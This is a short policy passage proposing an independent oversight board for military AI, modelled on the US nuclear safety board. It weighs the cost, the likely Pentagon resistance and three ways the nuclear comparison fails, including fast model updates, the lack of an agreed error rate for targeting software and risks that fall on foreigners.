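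A board like this for military AI could read test results and incident records, commission its own tests and publish an unclassified summary of each recommendation. The defence secretary would keep the final decision but could not ignore a finding without explanation. The board would cost little compared with the systems it oversaw. The nuclear board has spent roughly $40 million a year, a small fraction of the Pentagon's latest request for Maven. The Pentagon would probably resist, as the Energy Department did in 2018 when it restricted the nuclear board's access to some information and staff. Congress had to strengthen that board's rights in the defence act for fiscal 2020.

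The comparison with nuclear inspectors fails in three ways. A plutonium plant may run for decades with few changes, so a recommendation that takes months is still useful. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, an AI board that worked at the same pace would often report on a version no longer in use. Nuclear inspectors can also measure against radiation limits, whereas nobody has agreed on an acceptable error rate for software that proposes targets. Finally, the people living near American weapons plants could vote and complain to their senators, but those most at risk from a targeting mistake are foreigners with no such influence.

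The nuclear board's remit is also limited to the plants, so it has no role in how the armed forces use a finished weapon. An AI board with the same limit could tell Congress that a model confuses schools with barracks, but not whether officers had enough time to catch the error.
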